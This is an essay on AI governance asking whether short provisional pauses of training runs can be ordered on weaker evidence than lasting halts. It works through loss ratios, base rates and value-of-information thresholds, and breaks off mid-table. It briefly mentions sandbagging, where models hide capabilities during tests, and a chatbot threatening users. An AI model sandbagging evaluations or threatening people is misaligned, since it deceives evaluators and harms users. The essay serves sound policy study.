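# Whether short provisional pauses justify acting on weaker evidence of AI danger

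## What a provisional pause is, and the argument that it needs less proof

A provisional pause stops the training of an AI system for a fixed short time, usually days or weeks, while reviewers check evidence that the system may be dangerous. Some proposals for governing the most capable AI systems rely on roughly this kind of pause. The argument is that a short pause does little damage if the worry turns out to be mistaken, so an authority should need less evidence to order one than to shut a project down for good. Similarly, the smell of gas is enough reason to evacuate a building but not to demolish it.

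### Training runs and alarms

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the output improves on some measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts any computation that optimises parameters in this way as a training run. This includes pre-training, the long first phase on large datasets, and later phases such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters based on a score for each attempt.

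A frontier training run is one that should produce a model close to or beyond the best in existence. The usual rough marker is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that European Union law sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and that a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and so about twenty years to reach the EU threshold. Frontier developers therefore run thousands of chips at once. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and they can later resume from the last one, so a run is easy to interrupt in the narrow mechanical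 sense.

Predicting what the run will produce is much harder. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they settled for limiting the number of operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Evidence of danger therefore appears during the run or afterwards, and it appears in pieces. Here, "the alarm" means the first piece of evidence that a run may be dangerous.

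Many alarms come from capability tests. Evaluators give the model a task that would matter if it were real, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how far it gets. Alarms can also come from incidents, in which a model does something harmful or unauthorised in testing or in use, or from a developer's own statement of doubt. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This meant Astra might be able to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's evidence was a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Such alarms do lead to pauses. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, which Fortune's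 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports was the first time it had paused any development work over safety concerns.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is honest but hard to act on, because it applies equally well to a model that has the dangerous ability and to one that lacks it but whose limits the tests failed to find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after further evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had the ability. Test results in general are also ambiguous. A model that completes a hacking exercise may fail against a defended network, while a model that fails the exercise may have had poor tools or may have hidden what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises this last possibility, known as sandbagging.

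In a 2024 survey of 166 experts by Schuett and colleagues, respondents agreed that the limits of existing tests make it hard to set capability thresholds and to tell when a model has crossed one (a mean of 1.21 on a scale from −2 to 2). They agreed nearly as strongly (1.06) that the field lacks shared accounts of how a given capability would lead to harm. Respondents outside the private sector were much more concerned about the tests than those inside it (1.46 against 0.67). The tests have changed in the two years since the survey, but the Astra announcement suggests that the problem remains. Vague wording in company policies adds to the difficulty. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so people can disagree about whether even a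 clear test result crosses the threshold.

Incidents show that something harmful actually happened, which no test does, but their cause can be unclear. It may lie in the model, in a leaky test environment or in what somebody told the model to do, and it may not carry over to the next run. For example, OpenAI told reporters that Astra had no part in the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the hack, alongside the early evidence about Astra, as a reason for slowing down.

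An alarm about a safe run is a false alarm, and a dangerous run that continues is a miss. After an alarm, the authority has to decide whether to act before anyone knows which error it risks. The evidence threshold is the lowest probability of danger at which acting is better than not acting. A measure that "needs less proof" has a lower evidence threshold.

### How it differs from other ways of stopping

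A provisional pause starts with an alarm and ends on a set date. During the pause, a closer examination called the confirmatory review leads to a finding of danger or no danger. Other kinds of stop lack at least one of these parts, and the case for them is different.

A lasting halt has no planned end. The authority orders it because it considers the danger established, and anyone who wants to restart the run must show that something has changed. If the review during a provisional pause confirms the danger, the authority can order a lasting halt based on the review's findings rather than the original alarm.

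A general moratorium stops every training run of some class, regardless of what anyone has learned about a particular run. The best-known call for one, an open letter of March 2023, asked for at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Six months is a limited time, but no finding about a specific run would have started or ended that stop. To justify a moratorium that doesn't wait for an alarm, Scher and colleagues argue that developers may overshoot because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They add that a model which can do catastrophic harm merely by running is far harder to govern than one nobody has trained. This is a fair point against relying on provisional pauses alone, since they are no use where danger arrives without warning.

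Fixed waiting periods apply to everyone automatically. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, requires a country to give at least fourteen days' notice before it moves AI chips. This delay requires no evidence, and no one accuses the country of anything.

### Two proposals, and the evidence they ask for

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe a scheme in which failed tests would trigger a pause across the industry. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers are told and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett outline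 four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause, under which a regulator decides when work may resume.

Alaga and Schuett say the danger threshold "should be very high" because pausing is so intrusive. But the scheme exists to prevent severe harm, so it must also avoid false negatives, where a dangerous model triggers no response. They leave open how to balance these two concerns when deciding how much evidence to require.

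A defender of provisional pauses can fully accept the first half of that reasoning, that the bar is high because the stop is intrusive. This stop is very intrusive because it spreads from one company to the others, has no end date, and, Alaga and Schuett expect, could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. By the same reasoning, the bar should be lower for a stop that lasts two weeks and affects only one run.

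Another of their suggestions is less helpful to the defender. They think it might make sense to set the safety threshold for resuming above the danger threshold for pausing, so that a model has to pass a harder and more varied set of tests to resume. That caution seems right to me for a model with a proven dangerous capability. For a model that has only raised an alarm, it creates an odd middle zone where the results are too good to have triggered a pause but not good enough to end one.

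The draft treaty dates from November 2025 and comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Most of it concerns a general ban, possibly lasting decades, on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The pause power covers runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which an international technical body would approve and monitor, so it would mostly apply to models well behind today's frontier. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body may pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it deems it safe to proceed.

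The clause contains no standard of proof beyond the word "worrisome", no time limit and no duty to hold a review, although the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto the body's decisions. The same draft broadly requires stronger evidence for harsher measures. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires "credible information" and the Council's consensus. Sabotage or military action against a project requires "credible evidence" and must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The pattern is imperfect, since a pause with no end date could easily be more burdensome than an inspection, yet it requires less evidence.

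Scher and colleagues include a temporary emergency measure, but it applies to FLOP limits rather than pauses. The head of the technical body may change the limits at once if inaction poses a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council acts by consensus, so disagreement among its members is enough to end the change. A pause order, by contrast, continues until the technical body is satisfied or a Council member vetoes it. Applying the same thirty-day lapse to pause orders, and adding a duty to review them, would make them fully provisional.

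AI companies' own policies mostly leave pausing to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. A rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 is much more specific, and it requires proof to continue rather than proof to pause. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an immediate alert. If they cannot conclusively show within thirty minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

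It is unclear whether experts would support a rule like that for whole training runs. Schuett and colleagues' respondents gave only mild support (0.50) to using capability thresholds to decide on a pause in development, and only one of the survey's 98 statements divided them more. They gave more support (0.93) to pausing at red lines, meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. So they seem readier to stop when the danger is plain. But neither statement included a length for the pause, and someone who pictured an open-ended pause might well answer differently if asked about a two-week one.

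### The argument in four premises

The case for acting on weaker evidence can be set out as follows.

1. How much evidence an authority needs before it acts should depend on what each kind of error would cost.
2. A short pause costs little if the alarm is false.
3. The pause will yield information that can settle whether the run is dangerous.
4. If the review does not confirm the danger, the authority will lift the pause.

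*Conclusion:* an international body may order a short pause on evidence too weak to justify a lasting halt.

Premise 1 is that the standard of proof should depend on the decision. Courts, for example, require more evidence for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment, largely because convicting an innocent person is such a bad mistake. In the simplest case, the evidence threshold equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss, so making false alarms less harmful lowers the threshold. Premise 2 is that keeping a pause short makes a false alarm less harmful.

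Premise 3 gives the reason for ordering a short pause. If nobody learned anything during a two-week pause, it would only delay the same danger. The benefit is the value of information, which is how much the expected loss falls because a decision can wait for a further finding. For the premise to hold, the review must achieve a lot. If the reviewers still cannot rule the danger out after two weeks, the authority is in roughly the same position as at the start, but has no time left.

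Premise 2 depends on premise 4. If the pause stays in force after the review has found nothing, the false alarm does as much harm as a lasting halt of a safe run, and the reason for accepting weaker evidence no longer holds.

The argument lowers the evidence needed for a provisional pause, but it does not justify pausing on just any suspicion. It concerns an international body because the question of proof is more pressing when one party stops another, especially when the two answer to different governments. A company can pause its own training run on a hunch and owes nobody an explanation.

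Critics have two main objections. The first, against premise 2, is that a short pause may do significant harm. The second, against premise 4, is that the authority may not lift the pause even when the review finds no danger. If the second objection is right, premise 2 also fails.

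## How the costs of error set the evidence needed

Premise 1 says that the evidence needed should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. It is easiest to test in a simple case, with fewer options than real authorities usually have. Suppose an alarm has gone off about a training run, there will be no more tests, and an authority must either let the run continue or halt it permanently.

### The threshold for a final choice

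The choice has four possible outcomes. The two correct decisions are assigned a loss of zero for now. Failing to halt a dangerous run has a loss of L, and a lasting halt of a safe run has a loss of H.

| | Run is dangerous (probability p) | Run is safe (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | L | 0 |
| Halt | 0 | H |

The expected loss of an action is the average over its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, and halting has one of (1 − p)H. Halting is therefore better when

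pL > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L).

The fraction on the right is the evidence threshold. If failing to halt a dangerous run loses 1,000 units and halting a safe one loses 100, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The authority should then halt a run whenever the probability of danger is above that threshold, even if the run is probably safe.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so their units don't matter. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly halting were ten times as bad as missing a real danger, it would be 91%, which is closer to what people expect of a criminal conviction. Kaur (2026) derives the same rule for releasing a finished model in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Under that rule, a developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are no higher than the loss from needless delay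 divided by the loss from releasing an unsafe model.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it in medicine to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treating it is better than leaving it alone. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung.

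The medical version also helps to define L and H. *The threshold model revisited* starts from four values, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who has or lacks the disease. H is the difference treatment makes to a healthy patient, and L is the difference it makes to a sick one. Even a justified halt to a training run costs the developer money, so L is the loss from failing to halt a dangerous run minus the loss from halting it. Both L and H can cover more than money, as in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, which also allows psychological, social and opportunity costs.

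Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies the idea to AI, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency rooms accept a great many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price's slogan covers only L, the size of the potential damage. That is enough for deciding when a risk deserves serious attention, which is his purpose, because attention takes few resources, but an authority that wants to halt something also has to count H.

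Courts apply the same standard of proof to murder as to shoplifting, although freeing a murderer is much worse than freeing a shoplifter. This is partly because wrongly convicting someone of murder is also much worse, so the ratio between the costs of the two errors changes less than the stakes do. A fixed standard also stops officials from adjusting it to suit the defendant. This second reason favours setting the threshold for AI in advance for a whole class of runs, but that threshold can still be based on the costs of error.

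### From an alarm to a probability

The threshold is a probability of danger, so deciding whether an alarm meets it requires calculating how likely danger is given that the alarm fired. That calculation needs three figures: how common dangerous runs are (the base rate), how often the alarm fires on dangerous runs, and how often it fires on safe ones.

Suppose 1% of runs are dangerous, and an alarm fires on 90% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 are safe, but 990 of them also set it off. That makes 1,080 alarms, with eleven false alarms for each true one, so the probability of danger after an alarm is 90/1,080, or 8.3%.

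The 8.3% probability of danger after an alarm is just short of the 9.1% needed for a lasting halt. Halting all 1,080 runs would lose 990 × 100 = 99,000 units on the safe ones, while letting them all continue would lose 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 on the dangerous ones. The alarm is still useful evidence, since it raises the probability of danger from 1% to 8.3%, and passing the test lowers it to about 0.1%. A pause followed by a review has a lower threshold.

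The 8.3% is low because safe runs are so much more common than dangerous ones. Many people find it surprising, since a test that catches nine dangerous runs in ten sounds reliable. *Euston* (2026), a paper on a language model trained to catch false mathematical statements, contains a more extreme case. If about 1% of the statements in a realistic collection were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's warnings would be correct.

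An alarm is strong evidence of danger only if it fires much more often on dangerous systems than on safe ones. Kaur compares two testing campaigns that both draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models. One also does so with 10% of acceptable models, and the other with 85%. If 1% of models are dangerous, an alarm from the second campaign would raise the probability of danger only to about 1.06%. Yet evaluators usually publish the success rate, which could be the same for both campaigns.

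A single bad output can also be weak evidence. In another of Kaur's examples, evaluators give 520 prompts to a model whose rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Seeing one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 1.54, whereas the alarm in the main example multiplies the odds of danger by nine.

The worked example is also very sensitive to its inputs. If 1.1% of runs were dangerous rather than 1%, or the alarm fired on 9% of safe runs rather than 10%, the probability would pass 9.1% and the authority should halt. Nobody knows these rates anywhere near that precisely for frontier training runs. Evaluators can measure how often a test catches a dangerous model by trying it on a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The false alarm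 rate on acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

### Three things "weak evidence" can mean

The evidence in the example is weak because it supports only a low probability. People also call evidence weak when there is little of it or when experts disagree about it, and a provisional pause doesn't help equally in all three cases.

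In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgment. Two runs could each have an 8.3% probability of danger, even if evaluators have tested one far more than the other. The first estimate might come from so many tests that new results no longer change it, and the second from one quick test last week. If the choice is final, the formula correctly gives the same answer for both runs, because the authority has to act on the same probability either way.

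If the authority can wait, the two runs are very different. Suppose the quickly tested run can be given a second test that is as good as the first and whose errors are independent of the first test's. If the second test also raises an alarm, the probability of danger rises to 45%. If it doesn't, the probability falls back to 1%. Either result would settle what to do. The thoroughly tested run will still be at about 8.3% in two weeks, so pausing it would achieve nothing.

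A provisional pause is therefore useful when there is little evidence, because it allows time to gather more. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra is a good example, since it came after only a few days of tests and further evaluation settled the question in under four weeks.

Alarms would be more useful if they came with a rating of how strong their evidence is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this for audits of AI companies. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whatever that conclusion is. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and think the top two are not yet feasible, so for now any alarm would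 carry fairly modest assurance.

Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Suppose one expert thinks 1% of runs are dangerous and another thinks 20% are. After the same alarm, the first puts the probability of danger at 8.3% and the second at 69%. If a second, equally good test then finds nothing, its result exactly cancels the alarm, and the experts return to 1% and 20%. Although they agree completely about what both tests showed, the first expert wants the run to resume, while the second expert is still well above the 9.1% threshold and wants a lasting halt.

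A review can settle a disagreement that comes from missing facts if its results are strong enough to outweigh the experts' different starting points, but not one that comes from different views of AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the probability of humans losing control of AI as particularly contested, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of interpreting and extrapolating from the available evidence. A few weeks of tests on one model would probably leave most of that dispute unresolved.

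### When the stakes overwhelm the evidence

The threshold falls towards zero as L grows, which is awkward because many people who worry about AI think L could be enormous. The table keeps H at 100 and uses the probabilities from the worked example: 8.3% after an alarm, 1% before any test, and about 0.1% after a test that raised no alarm.

| L | Evidence threshold | Runs the authority should halt for good |
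|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | None |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | Runs with an alarm |
| 20,000 | 0.50% | Also runs that nobody has tested |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | All runs, including those that passed |

By the bottom row, the test no longer makes any difference. The argument was meant to show how much evidence an authority needs, but here it implies that the authority needs none. A provisional pause would also be pointless, since the authority should already have halted everything.

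An extreme version of this problem is known as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where he pointed out that the size of a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Bostrom (2009) illustrates the problem with a story in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is about a hundred happy days, and he values the wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

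One reply is that AI risk is different because its probability isn't tiny. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" notes that people routinely insure against, or try to prevent, risks of about one in a million, and argues that risks at least that probable should not raise the worry. I think this answers the comparison with the mugger, but it doesn't save the threshold, because the failures in the table all occur at ordinary probabilities, between 0.1% and 8.3%.

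A better reply is to examine L more closely. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that the relevant number is the probability of changing the outcome, rather than the probability of doom. If a rival would soon train a similar model anyway, halting one run might prevent only a tenth of the expected harm, which would lower L from 1,000 to 100 and raise the threshold to 50%. An authority that can halt every similar run has a stronger case for a low threshold than one that can halt only a single company's runs.

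Others would change the decision rule. In Russell's (2022) *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, which continues Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This is sensible advice for an authority whose figure for L comes from a long chain of speculation. But there may be no fully satisfactory rule. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that similar problems arise without expected utility theory. They call a theory "reckless" if it implies that a large enough prize is always worth pursuing at tiny odds, and they show that such a theory conflicts with some very plausible principles. The alternative is a "timid" theory, under which it is sometimes right to turn down an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.

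The objection limits the argument for provisional pauses. In the worked example, the alarm is too weak to justify a lasting halt only if missing a dangerous run is less than eleven times as bad as wrongly halting a safe one. Someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad doesn't need a lower threshold for short pauses and should support a general moratorium, as Scher and colleagues do. The provisional pause is a proposal for people who think that both errors are serious and that neither is vastly worse than the other.

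### Precaution against precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere. He argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, also forbids most precautions, because they might cause serious harm too. Banning a drug, for example, protects people from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. A principle that rules out both acting and not acting gives no guidance. The objection is relevant to current AI policy, since Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, treats the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle.

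Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the AI version of the case forcefully. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

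This is the same threshold formula with different numbers. A miss loses the 40 years people would otherwise have had, and never launching a safe system loses the other 1,360, so H/(H + L) is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. At the opposite extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a one-off risk of extinction when AI takes over acceptable only below 0.28%, which corresponds to a miss about 356 times as bad as forgoing the benefits. The two thresholds differ mostly because the works make different assumptions about what is at stake, so better tests of AI models would do little to narrow the gap.

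Bostrom gets his result partly by counting only people who already exist. He acknowledges this and leaves future generations to later work. Haggstrom objects to that choice in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that many people care about those who will live after them and that few would accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for living to a thousand. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. These objections would lower the 97% considerably, though it is hard to say by how much.

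The 97% also doesn't apply directly to an authority's decision about a single run, because Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Halting one run for good usually delays the benefits only until somebody completes a similar run safely, so its H is much smaller than 1,360 years of life per person. For many scenarios, Bostrom recommends developing quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, although he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

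Sunstein's objection to a strong precautionary principle seems decisive to me, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because the formula already includes H. If halting has grave risks of its own, H rises and so does the threshold. When H and L are both 1,000, the authority needs a probability above 50%. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that the precautions don't create comparable dangers. His critique does rule out counting the whole future of humanity in L while counting only a company's lost revenue in H.

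### Deciding without reliable numbers

Both p and L are guesses, and some critics think this makes the exercise meaningless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates.

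Risk estimates can differ widely even when there is a track record. Price recounts that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Realistic uncertainty about the formula's inputs can easily make it too imprecise to guide a decision. Suppose the authority knows only that between 0.3% and 3% of runs are dangerous. After the same alarm, the probability of danger is between 2.6% and 22%. Suppose also that missing a dangerous run is between 3 and 30 times as bad as halting a safe one, which puts the threshold for halting between 3.2% and 25%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the authority cannot tell whether the probability of danger exceeds the threshold.

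An authority that lets a run continue at an 8.3% probability of danger is treating a missed danger as less than eleven times as bad as a wrongful halt, even if nobody has written that ratio down. Writing it down at least lets other people object. Kaur suggests that evaluators who publish a clean safety result should state the loss ratio and the starting odds behind their standard of evidence. A body with the power to stop training could do the same before the first alarm, when it doesn't yet know whose run it will be stopping.

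The uncertainties also differ in how much a pause can reduce them. Tests during the pause can change p a lot, but the authority will learn very little from them about how much humanity loses if a cure for cancer comes a year late, or how to weigh that loss against a small chance of disaster.

### The evidence dilemma

The same disagreement has run through AI policy since at least 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California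 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its own assessment on this dilemma, as described in an earlier edition of the international report.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the dilemma alone doesn't favour either side. It describes the two errors in the table at the start, without the numbers. They report one case where companies acted on evidence far short of proof. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Under premise 1, a developer should act this way when the precaution is much less burdensome than withholding the model.

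Advocates of "evidence-based" AI policy mostly accept that premise too. Casper and colleagues quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who ask for a high standard of evidence when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Read literally, this allows a lower standard when the commitment is small. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, takes a different position. He would keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

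Casper and colleagues think that people often demand too much evidence, and that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and much of the research comes from people with ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades trying to delay regulation by calling for more research. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that any particular call is wrong, and some of the people now asking for evidence have no obvious stake in delay.

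Their distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful for this question. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to go ahead with process rules, which produce the missing evidence and impose little burden.

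A provisional pause is partly a process rule, because it produces evidence, and partly a substantive one, because it stops a developer from doing something. Casper and colleagues call the downside of mistakenly requiring a company to register a model "practically negligible", because the company only has to do some extra paperwork. The downside of a mistaken pause would not be negligible for a company that had to leave thousands of chips idle. Their argument therefore supports acting on weak evidence only to the extent that the pause costs the company little and the review produces the evidence.

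## How adding a review lowers the evidence needed

When the authority in the worked example could only let a run continue or halt it permanently, its evidence threshold was 9.1%. A provisional pause lets the authority wait for a review before making that decision.

The benefit of deciding after a review is called the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer explained how to calculate it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory". The calculation starts with the expected loss from the best decision available now. It then subtracts the average expected loss from the best decision after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is.

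Suppose the probability of danger is 5%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units if the run continues and 0.95 × 100 = 95 units if it is halted, so continuing is the better immediate decision. A review has value only if it could change that decision. A reviewer who never made a mistake would reduce the expected loss to zero, so perfect information is worth 50 units. At this probability, no review could justify a pause that causes a loss of more than 50 units.

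### Testing before treating

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, applied this reasoning to a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is best in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes adding a test as splitting the single treatment threshold in two.

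The split happens because a test is most useful when a doctor is nearly indifferent between treating and not treating. When the doctor strongly favors one option, even a surprising result would not change the decision, so the patient would go through the test without benefit.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas in a general form. They trace part of the arithmetic back to 1884, when Charles Sanders Peirce used it to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. The formulas apply to AI if letting a run continue replaces withholding treatment, a lasting halt replaces treating, and a pause with a confirmatory review replaces the test.

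### The two thresholds for a pause

The review adds three numbers to the model: the share s of dangerous runs that it detects, the share f of safe runs that it wrongly flags as dangerous, and the loss c from the pause itself. In the example, s is 0.8, f is 0.1 and c is 2 units, a fiftieth of the loss from halting a safe run for good. The authority halts the run for good if the review finds danger and lets it resume otherwise.

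| | Run is dangerous (probability p) | Run is safe (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | L | 0 |
| Pause and review | c + (1 − s)L | c + fH |
| Halt | 0 | H |

The expected loss of pausing is therefore

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fH.

The first term is certain, the second comes from dangerous runs that the review clears, and the third from safe runs that it condemns. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, so pausing is better than continuing when

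p > (c + fH) / (sL + fH).

Halting has an expected loss of (1 − p)H, so pausing is better than halting when

p < ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − s)L).

With the example's numbers, the lower threshold is 12/810, or 1.5%, and the upper one is 88/290, or 30%. At a 5% probability of danger, the review cuts the expected loss from 50 to 19.5. Dangerous runs that the review misses account for 10 of this, and safe runs that it wrongly judges dangerous account for 9.5. The pause itself adds 2, for a total of 21.5, which is less than half the expected loss from continuing.

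The authority can thus act on about a sixth of the probability it needed when a lasting halt was its only option. The review also raises the probability needed for a lasting halt from 9.1% to 30%, which developers might welcome.

The alarm in the worked example went off on 1,080 of 10,000 runs, and 90 of those 1,080 were dangerous. Pausing all 1,080 loses 2,160 units. The review correctly identifies 72 of the dangerous runs but clears the other 18, which loses 18,000 units. It also wrongly finds 99 of the 990 safe runs dangerous, and halting those loses another 9,900. The total loss is 30,060 units, compared with 90,000 for letting all 1,080 runs continue and 99,000 for halting them all.

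Even then, the authority halts more safe runs (99) than dangerous ones (72), so a finding of danger raises the probability of danger from 8.3% to 42%. Halting is still right, since 42% is far above 9.1% and there are no more tests to run. A finding of no danger lowers the probability to 2%.

The order of the two tests also matters. Böttcher and Felder argue that when a second test follows only a positive first one, it is better to begin with a test that is cheap and seldom positive. In this example, an untested run has a 1% probability of danger, which is below the 1.5% threshold, so the authority should not pause runs at random. If it paused all 10,000 runs, the pauses alone would cost 20,000 units, about nine times as much as pausing only the runs with an alarm.

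*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) supports a similar arrangement for releasing finished AI systems. In its model, the best policy is for a regulator either to allow a release or to require a trial on a limited number of users, and then to decide on full release from the results. The decision goes to a regulator because developers in the model are more optimistic about harms than the rest of society. In the same way, a developer who put the probability of danger at 1% where the authority put it at 8.3% could apply the pause formula correctly and still carry on training. Guerreiro and colleagues add that if trials had a fixed cost, some systems would get neither a trial nor a release, just as the authority here halts runs above 30% without a review.

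### What limits the gain

The review is worth most when the probability of danger is exactly at the old 9.1% threshold, where continuing and halting are equally bad. Böttcher and Felder show this for medical tests. At that point, the review reduces the expected loss by

(s − f)HL / (H + L),

which is 63.6 units in the example. A pause that costs more than this is never the best option, whatever the probability of danger. If a review condemned safe runs as often as dangerous ones, s − f would be zero and even a free pause would be pointless.

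The limit of 63.6 is far above the loss of 2 from a pause, but the range in which pausing is best narrows steadily as c approaches that limit. The table changes one input at a time.

| | Pausing beats continuing above | Halting beats pausing above |
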